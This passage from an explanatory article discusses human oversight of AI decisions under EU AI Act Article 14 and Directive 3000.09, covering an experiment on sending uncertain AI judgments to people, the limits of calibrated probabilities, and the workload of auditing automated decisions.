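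People's disagreement with a confident AI lowered accuracy on average, which is awkward for a law that relies on their ability to override AI. But Article 14 is also meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. A rejected job applicant may need someone who can hear an objection and correct the decision, even if that person makes slightly more mistakes than the software.

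The experiment also counted every mistake equally. If an AI gives a 95 percent probability that a Wikipedia statement is false, letting it decide makes sense. But if a well-calibrated AI gave each of 1,000 scans a 95 percent probability of being free of cancer, clearing them automatically would miss about 50 cancers. A hospital would need a much stricter threshold, and few scans might meet it.

The arrangement depends on the AI's probabilities accurately reflecting how likely it is to be wrong. The researchers could adjust those probabilities because they had thousands of statements with known answers, but a military targeting system may have no such record for a new war. People would also never review the errors the AI made with high confidence. Patriot's software classified the British Tornado as an incoming missile, and a rule that sent only uncertain tracks to the crew might have removed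 even the brief check the crew made.

As AI improves, people can add less to its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with internet access. The best arrangement would still send 13.9 percent of statements to people, but would be right only about 0.4 percentage points more often than the AI alone. If people made every decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall from 86.4 to 83.0 percent. These estimates assume that people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

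Article 14 allows an arrangement like this, because people can oversee a system without approving each decision. Directive 3000.09 similarly lets commanders set the conditions for a weapon's use in advance. But someone still has to check the automated decisions for mistakes. If an error happens once in 1,000 decisions, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours to review a million decisions.
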